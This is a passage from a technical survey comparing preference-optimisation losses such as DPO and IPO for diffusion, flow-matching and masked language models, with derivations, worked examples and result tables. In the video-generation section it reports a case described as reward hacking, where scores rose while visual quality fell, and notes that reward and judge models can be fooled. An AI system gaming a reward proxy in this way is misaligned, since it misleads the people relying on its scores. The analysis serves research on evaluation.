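The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives most of the derivation. Let x₀ be the finished image and x_T the pure noise, with T steps between them. The reward now applies to the whole path from x_T to x₀, and the KL penalty compares the policy's distribution over paths with the reference policy's. This penalty is at least as strict as one on finished images, because two models can produce the same images by different paths. The algebra is the same as in the original DPO derivation, with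 paths in place of answers.

A comparison record contains only the finished images, so the loss averages over the paths that could have led to each:

−log σ( β × average of [ log-ratio of the path to x₀⁺ − log-ratio of the path to x₀⁻ ] )

The average is inside the log-sigmoid, where a single sampled path is a poor substitute for it. Because −log σ is convex, its value at an average is never more than the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). Moving the average outside therefore gives an upper bound on the loss, and training can minimise this bound one pair of paths at a time.

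Each path still has up to 1,000 steps. Its probability is a product over the steps, so its log-ratio is a sum, provided both models start from the same distribution of noise. Write Δ_t for the log-ratio of step t on the preferred path minus that of step t on the rejected path. The sum of the Δ_t is T times their average, so the same inequality gives

−log σ( β Σ Δ_t ) ≤ average over t of −log σ( βTΔ_t )

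and one randomly chosen step per record is enough.

Sampling the paths by which the policy could have reached a given image also takes too much computation. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) explains that the derivation replaces these paths with the noising process from ordinary training, which adds noise to x₀. This is an approximation, so the final loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the original one.

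Finally, each denoising step has a Gaussian distribution, and the logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus a scaled squared distance. The log-ratio of a step therefore becomes a difference between two squared errors. Let d be the policy's squared error in predicting the added noise, minus the reference policy's error on the same noisy image. The Diffusion-DPO loss for one record is then

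−log σ( −B (d⁺ − d⁻) )

where B is β times T times a weight for the noise level, which developers usually treat as constant. (The textbook's last formula leaves out the log-sigmoid, while *PopAlign* (2024) keeps it. Without it, every record would push with constant strength, as in the "unlikelihood" baseline.)

### One update with four errors

Suppose the network's errors on one record, averaged over pixels, are as follows.

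| Image | Reference error | Policy error | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.1200 | 0.1192 | −0.0008 |
| Rejected | 0.1300 | 0.1296 | −0.0004 |

The policy has improved on both images, but more on the preferred one. With B = 2,500, the quantity inside the sigmoid is −2,500 × (−0.0008 + 0.0004) = 1. The loss is 0.31 and the record's weight is 0.27. The next step lowers the policy's error on the preferred image and raises it on the rejected one. If the errors become 0.1191 and 0.1299, the quantity inside the sigmoid rises to 2 and the loss falls to 0.13.

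Changes in the fourth decimal place therefore have a large effect on the loss. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives 2,500 as an example of B in practice and reports that existing methods need gradient clipping and learning rates as low as 10⁻⁸ to remain stable.

The squared errors here measure how well the network predicts noise, and *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes them as a proxy for likelihood. Diffusion-DPO puts them into a logistic loss. IPO's loss squares a different quantity, the distance between the margin and its target, and can be applied to the same proxy.

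### Getting worse at both images

In this setting, likelihood displacement is a rise in the error on the preferred image. If the policy's errors in the example were 0.1204 and 0.1320, it would denoise both images worse than the reference policy. The loss would still be only 0.02, because the error on the rejected image would have risen five times as much.

*Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that pushing too hard against the rejected image can worsen the preferred one, so it scales down the rejected image's gradient. *MotionFlux* (2025), which generates human movement from text, instead adds the ordinary training loss on the preferred sample. The first remedy corresponds to the weaker push used for text models, and the second to the likelihood term.

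*PrefPI* (2026) caps how much the rejected sample's error can contribute to the loss and penalises increases beyond the cap. The cap and other changes, including buffers of recent good and bad samples, made repeated rounds of Diffusion-DPO much more stable, but the result doesn't show how much the cap contributed by itself.

### Flow matching and video

Many current generators use flow matching instead, and *AnyID* (2026) describes one version, rectified flow, as the predominant choice for video. A noisy sample is (1 − t) times the data plus t times the noise, and the network predicts the velocity, which is the noise minus the data. The starting noise determines the rest of the generation path, so there are no step probabilities to compare.

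Li and colleagues add noise to each step and correct the velocity so that the distribution of samples at every time stays the same. The steps are then Gaussian, and the derivation yields the Diffusion-DPO loss with velocity errors in place of noise errors.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, adapt Diffusion-DPO to rectified flow, where the squared noise error is (1 − t)² times the squared velocity error. Substituting this into the Diffusion-DPO loss replaces the constant β with β(1 − t)², which is a hundredth of β at t = 0.9, where the sample is mostly noise. They found that a constant β worked better.

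They had professional annotators compare 182,000 pairs of videos from 12 generators on visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt. They trained a reward model, VideoReward, on these comparisons and used the average of its three scores to relabel the training data. The baselines were supervised fine-tuning on the preferred videos and reward-weighted regression, which imitates higher-scoring videos more strongly. They also used VideoReward to evaluate the results. The last three columns give each model's win rate against the starting model on the VideoGen-Eval prompts, and VBench is a separate automatic test.

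| Method | VBench | Visual quality | Motion quality | Prompt agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.3 | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% |
| Reward-weighted regression | 82.3 | 59.1% | 69.7% | 48.4% |
| DPO, β(1 − t)² | 80.9 | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% |
| DPO, constant β | 83.4 | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% |

Liu and colleagues describe the result with the time-dependent β as reward hacking. The win rates alone don't establish this, because a policy can raise the average of three scores while lowering one of them. When they steered the starting model during generation with the gradient of a reward for only visual and motion quality, the win rates were almost the same, at 86%, 93% and 27%. The lower VBench score and the visual artifacts they describe are better evidence that quality fell.

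The win rates of the constant-β model probably overstate its improvement, because VideoReward both judged the model and supplied its training labels. Excluding ties, VideoReward agrees with human choices 74% of the time. Liu and colleagues report that human reviewers also confirmed the improvement when they compared the model with the starting model.

They suggest that a small β at high noise levels lets the policy overfit there. But β also scales the gradient, so at t = 0.9 the time-dependent version starts with a gradient a hundred times weaker. That gradient fades only after a change a hundred times larger, so the outcome depends on how long training runs. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) also treats the strength of optimisation at each time step as one of the main differences between reward-based methods for these models. *SIPO* (2025) finds that some time steps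 carry more preference information than others and clips or masks the less informative ones.

Over-optimisation remains a risk with a constant β. When Liu and colleagues trained for longer, their videos became much worse even as some scores improved. They limited this decline by training only a small set of added parameters. They also warn that VideoReward can keep giving high scores to videos that people find clearly worse.

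Lost diversity is harder to notice because each image may look fine by itself. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) measures it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using one test of whether images match their prompts and another of whether they contain readable text. Compared with KL-penalised training at the same reward, penalising changes in the distribution of generated images increased diversity by up to 29% and reduced drift from the starting model by up to 12%. The experiment optimised an explicit reward rather than recorded comparisons, but its baselines use the kind of penalty from which DPO is derived. The results therefore suggest that this penalty can allow a loss of diversity that isn't needed to reach the same reward.

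### Squared-error losses for images

*GenRM-Flow* (2026) writes IPO for flow matching as

[ (d⁻ − d⁺) − 1/(2β) ]²

This formula has no factor for the number of steps, so β has to be much larger than in a text model. With the four invented errors, the margin d⁻ − d⁺ is 0.0004. At β = 0.1, IPO's target margin would be 5. The preferred image's error can fall by at most its current 0.1192, so reaching the target would require raising the rejected image's error to about 40 times its normal level. At β = 2,500 the target is 0.0002, half the current margin, so IPO would reduce the margin, while DPO would still increase it.

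There is little evidence on whether IPO or DPO works better for images. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) applied IPO to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared it with an adaptive version designed for data in which a minority disagrees. The sample images showed the same pattern as with DPO, but they don't compare IPO with DPO.

Li and colleagues argue that DPO's weight shrinks too early for image models, which need long training in small steps to refine details. Their Linear-DPO replaces the weight σ(−z) with 0.5 − 0.2z, limited to a maximum of 1 and a small positive minimum, where z is −B(d⁺ − d⁻), the stand-in for βh. Between those limits, the new weight is the negative slope of the loss (z − 2.5)²/10, so the method is a squared error with a target five times IPO's. Unlike IPO, it keeps increasing the margin past the target because the minimum weight is positive, so unanimous labels again have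 no finite optimum.

For z between −2.5 and 2.5, the new weight differs from DPO's by less than 0.08. Li and colleagues report better results than supervised fine-tuning and earlier Diffusion-DPO variants on two diffusion models and one flow-matching model. The gains probably come more from their other changes than from the straight-line weight. They stop B from scaling the step size, which allows normal learning rates. They also let the reference policy slowly follow the policy being trained, so the reference no longer anchors training to the starting model.

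### Language models that fill in masks

A masked diffusion language model starts with every token of the answer hidden and fills them in over several steps, in no fixed order. It has no exact log-probability for a finished answer either. The usual substitute is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). To estimate it for an answer of L tokens, one hides l of them at random, adds up the log-probabilities the model gives the hidden tokens, and multiplies the sum by L/l. If two of four tokens are hidden and have log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.1, the estimate is 2 × (−1.6) = −3.2. Hiding two tokens that are easier to predict might give −1.2. The ELBO is the average over all such draws.

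Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, used these estimates in DPO to fine-tune LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model. They approximate βh by combining four ELBOs, one from each model for each answer. A difference between lower bounds is not a bound, so the method relies on the gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability being small. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found this gap negligible for well-trained models.

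The loss is biased upward even though the estimated score is correct on average. Suppose the true score is 2 and the random draws give 0 or 4 equally often. The loss should be 0.13, but the average of the losses at 0 and 4 is 0.36. The average weight is also too large, 0.26 instead of 0.12, so training keeps adjusting the policy for a record it already fits. Using more records reduces the variance of the total loss but not this bias, which shrinks only if each score becomes less noisy. Zhu and colleagues prove that the bias is at most the average standard deviation of the scores. The bias arises because the loss is a convex function of the score, a property that Diffusion-DPO also uses to obtain its upper bound.

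A squared error is also biased, and its bias equals the variance of the score. With a target of ½, the loss at a score of 2 is 2.25, while the average loss over scores of 0 and 4 is 6.25. The difference of 4 is the variance. Two independent estimates of the score would remove the bias, because the product of their differences from the target averages 2.25. The logistic loss has no such simple correction. Being easier to correct could be an advantage for IPO in diffusion models, but Zhu and colleagues tested only DPO.

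They reduce the noise by using more draws for each ELBO, whose variance falls as 1/n for n draws. They also give each draw a different masking level instead of drawing several masks at one level. The estimate then averages over the differences between levels as well as between masks, without extra computation.

The remaining change is to use the same masks for the policy and the reference policy. If the two models' estimates each have variance V and their correlation is ρ, the difference has variance 2V(1 − ρ). At the start of training the two models are identical, so ρ is 1 and every score is zero, whereas separate masks would give random scores. Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling, though statisticians usually call it common random numbers. Diffusion-DPO does the same by measuring both models' errors on the same noisy image. *MedicalDPO* (2026), which turns CT scans into PET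 images, also uses the same noise for the preferred and rejected images.

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs. They collected the data internally, used a reward model to rank answers and replaced some answers with text from stronger models. The table shows accuracy on school maths problems (GSM8K) and programming tasks (HumanEval), and scores on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to general questions.

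| Draws per ELBO | Variance of the score | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4, at one masking level | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4, at four levels | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8, at eight levels | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4, at four levels, separate masks | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

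LLaDA 1.5, the version with eight draws, needs about eight times as much computation as a single draw, although Zhu and colleagues put the total at less than 0.5% of the computation used for the original training. Preference training with one draw provides 3.5 of the 4.3 points gained on Arena-Hard, but only 1.5 of the 4.7 points gained on GSM8K. Noise reduction therefore seems to matter more for the maths problems in GSM8K.

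The run with separate masks fits the theory less well. Its scores had about a thousand times the variance of those in the matching run with shared masks, which would make most weights close to 0 or 1 more or less at random. It still beat the untrained model on GSM8K and had the best Arena-Hard result. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks expose the model to more varied data. The result also suggests that much of the benefit on these benchmarks comes from the preference data, whether or not each record is weighted correctly.

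## Whether the choice of loss changes results

A fair test of two losses changes only the loss and keeps the starting model and preference data the same. *RainbowPO* points out that papers proposing new variants of DPO each claim to beat it, but use different models, data and measures. Comparisons that tune several losses under one set-up find much smaller differences than these papers report, and DPO and IPO usually perform about equally well.

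### What makes the tests hard

The same β restrains the policy more under some losses than others, so comparing two losses at the same β isn't necessarily fair. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) therefore tuned eight losses separately, in most cases with at least six values of β and three or four learning rates. It used Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Across its six set-ups, the best β for DPO ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 and was 2 to 10 times the best β for IPO.

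Hu and colleagues reused β values in the opposite order, 0.05 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO. A difference in code could explain the reversal. Gorbatovski and colleagues summed IPO's log-ratios over tokens. If the earlier code averaged them, its β of 0.5 set the same target for 200-token answers as a β of 0.0025 in the summed version, which is well within the range Gorbatovski and colleagues found.

The learning rate matters as much as β. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, trained OLMo 3 7B with DPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and got the best results at a β of about 0.02. At 0.002, the model lost almost all its performance. Yet Gorbatovski and colleagues' best DPO run on Llama 3.1 8B used a β of 0.003, with a learning rate ten times lower. The models and data also differed, but copying β from one paper and the learning rate from another is risky. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas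 (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that the best learning rate changes with model size and that good settings for one dataset don't carry over to another.

Losses also differ in how many settings they have. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists one for IPO and three for KTO, which uses individually rated answers instead of pairs. The same number of tuning runs therefore covers KTO's settings less thoroughly.

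Even a thorough search tends to overstate the best run's score if the same benchmark is used to select that run and report its result. Suppose 24 settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.8 points, which is typical of AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length. The top-scoring setting will then look about 1.6 points better than it is. Selecting by validation loss would avoid this, but Mahadik and colleagues found that the settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those that did best on benchmarks.

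The benchmarks often depend on a judge model, and these models favour longer answers. *RainbowPO* cites earlier work in which a model's win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in its answers. Correcting for length helps, but the judge can still be wrong in other ways. The two judges in *RainbowPO*, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, match human judgements only about two-thirds of the time.

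### DPO and IPO side by side

Two further comparisons used Llama 3 8B Instruct, among other models. *RainbowPO* had the model write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and tuned the DPO and IPO settings separately. The survey of DPO by Liu and colleagues compares nine losses on four starting models, following the set-up of Meng and colleagues. It reports the average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Dutulescu and colleagues trained on 209,000 pairs and averaged scores on 11 tests of maths, reasoning, code and question answering over three runs.

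| Comparison | Starting model | Measure | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Summaries, win rate | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard | 19.0 | 19.1 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Six maths tests | 30.2 | 30.0 |
| | Qwen 2.5 14B | Six maths tests | 32.8 | 32.3 |
| *RainbowPO*, one pass | Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 38.0 | 34.8 |
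| Liu and colleagues | Mistral 7B Base | Six tests | 26.8 | 26.5 |
| | Llama 3 8B Base | Six tests | 33.9 | 34.4 |
| | Mistral 7B Instruct | Six tests | 34.2 | 34.0 |
| | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Six tests | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Dutulescu and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B | Eleven tests | 41.0 | 40.7 |

Most of these gaps are too small to interpret. The summary test used 500 posts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. On Arena-Hard, the intervals extend almost two points either way. In the OLMo comparison, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors if the 11 tests vary independently. Dutulescu and colleagues took IPO's settings from earlier work and tried other values of β only for DPO and their own method, so IPO may have scored higher with tuning.

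IPO's clearest win was on Mistral 7B, where its length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of 24.5% was the highest of the eight losses Gorbatovski and colleagues compared. SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score for the same starting model.

IPO most clearly underperformed DPO in *RainbowPO*. After one pass over the data, it trailed DPO by about three points with either judge. After three passes, IPO scored 2.4 points lower than DPO according to GPT-4 Turbo but 0.4 points higher according to Llama 3 70B, both corrected for length. The answers had similar lengths after one pass, so length doesn't explain the first gap. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation than usual because the two losses were tuned separately. But the training runs weren't repeated, and the code came from TRL, a library that in 2024 changed how it handles length in such losses. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect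 of IPO's squared error from the effects of its implementation or chance.

The many ties may arise partly because, at their best settings, the DPO and IPO loss curves have almost the same shape over the range that training covers. On Llama 3.1 8B, IPO did best at β = 0.001, which sets a target margin of 500. When training has raised a record's margin to 50, IPO's gradient is still 90% of its initial size, and DPO's, at its best β of 0.003, is 93%. The raw gradients of the two losses differ greatly in size, but the Adam optimiser removes most of that difference. A target this distant also gives up most of the protection that Azar and colleagues designed IPO to provide.

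The similarity of the curves doesn't explain every tie. On Qwen 2.5 7B, IPO's best target was a margin of 10, which answers of a few hundred tokens can easily reach, and DPO and IPO still scored within 0.2 points of each other. The four seeds in the maths tests don't make that result much more certain. Scores varied between seeds by about 0.3 points after DPO or IPO, and by 0.2 and 0.7 points for the two base models, which had neither kind of training, so the seeds probably reflect randomness in generating answers, not differences between training runs.

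The choice of evaluation measure can affect results more than the choice between DPO and IPO. In *RainbowPO*, one pass of DPO raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 22.9% to 38.0%. In the survey, DPO lowered the same model's average on the six tests from 38.6 to 38.2, and all nine losses lowered the average of Mistral 7B Instruct. Preference training can evidently raise a model's win rate substantially without improving its knowledge or reasoning.

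### Where larger differences appear

Gorbatovski and colleagues found a clearer division between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO or ORPO's comparison term, depends on the difference between two answers' scores. A pointwise loss also separately raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected one's. On Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise losses scored 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard, and the four pointwise losses scored 13.5% to 17.3%. Results were mixed on the 3-billion-parameter model.

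The eight losses differ in other ways, so a better test keeps the score fixed and changes only how the loss uses it. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this with two further scores on the maths tests. With Qwen 2.5 14B, the pairwise version did better by 2.4 points for one score and 0.9 points for the other. With the 7-billion-parameter model, both gaps were 0.3 points or less.

Pointwise losses may waste some of a model's capacity. If all answers to one prompt have high scores, a pointwise loss trains the model to correct their general level, which doesn't affect their order. A pairwise loss doesn't depend on that level. In simulations with very small networks, this put pointwise losses at a disadvantage when the networks were of intermediate size. The smallest networks couldn't correct the level anyway, and the largest could correct it and still learn the order.

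Cal-DPO counts as pointwise because it adds a squared error on each answer's own log-ratio to a logistic comparison. It scored 15.2% on Arena-Hard, against 19.1% for IPO, and 31.0% on the maths tests with Qwen 2.5 14B, against 32.3% for IPO. IPO also uses a squared error but matched DPO in both cases, so a squared error by itself doesn't seem to explain Cal-DPO's lower scores.

ORPO's results vary the most. In the survey, it has the highest average of the nine losses on Mistral 7B Base and the lowest on Mistral 7B Instruct. (Liu and colleagues also name it the best on Llama 3 8B Base, but SLiC-HF ranks first in their table.) In *RainbowPO*, ORPO left the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct unchanged at 22.9%.

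Experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that differences attributed to the loss can come from the training stages or from an untuned β. On Llama 3.1 8B, the original one-stage version of ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Moving the likelihood term into a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning raised this to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. In a related set-up, adding a β to the odds ratio and tuning it gained another 3.5 points. For ASFT, a pointwise relative of ORPO, tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 raised the win rate on summaries by 43 points.

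*RainbowPO* found that length normalisation had a larger effect than the squared error. Dividing DPO's log-ratios by answer length raised the length-corrected win rate by 2.4 points according to GPT-4 Turbo and by 3.6 according to Llama 3 70B, and made answers about 10% shorter. The full RainbowPO method combines this with two other changes to DPO and a longer learning-rate warm-up. Its length-corrected win rate reached 51.7% after three passes through the training data, compared with 43.7% for tuned DPO.

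Changing the loss can also widen the range of settings that work. GAW-PO weakens DPO's push against tokens in the rejected answer whose gradients agree with those of the preferred answer. At β = 0.1, it beat DPO by one point on average. At β = 0.002, DPO collapsed, but GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.8, which was higher than DPO's at any β tested. Random weights with the same mean did worse, so the benefit doesn't come only from a weaker push. However, computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run. The results also come from the method's inventors, who tested it on a single starting model.

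### How many runs a comparison needs

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 DPO variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five seeds each. ORPO scored highest at 53.9%, 4.1 points above standard DPO. Even this lead was not statistically significant, because its p-value was 0.013 and the threshold, corrected for the number of comparisons, was 0.0026.

That isn't evidence that the variants are equal. ORPO's scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Given that, the reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 2.3 points for DPO. If two losses both vary as much as DPO, five runs of each can reliably detect only differences of about four points or more. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 80 runs of each, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. Larger models may vary less, but few developers could afford the runs needed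 to check.

The paper puts the effect of the loss at about 1 point, compared with 10 for the type of training and 50 for model size, and concludes that standard DPO is good enough. The ranking is plausible, but the numbers depend on the range of options tested. Testing a wider range of model sizes would increase the measured effect of size, as including a badly tuned loss would for the choice of loss. An earlier study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), had already examined the effects of the preference data, the reward model and the training prompts as well as the algorithm.

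### Losses in published recipes

Some 2025 models, including OLMo 3, were still trained with DPO. According to Dutulescu and colleagues, OLMo 3's DPO stage follows supervised fine-tuning and uses a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs.

Liu and colleagues report that Llama's developers added a likelihood term to DPO to stabilise training and keep the log-probabilities of preferred answers from falling. In *RainbowPO*, adding such a term to length-normalised DPO lowered win rates by an average of 2.3 points. These findings are compatible, because maintaining the probability of the preferred answers in the training data doesn't necessarily lead the model to generate the answers a judge likes best.

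These recipes are too few to show how common each loss is, and a developer's choice of DPO doesn't mean that the developer compared it fairly with IPO and found IPO worse. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* lists savings in computation and engineering work as DPO's advantages over PPO, but IPO offers the same savings.
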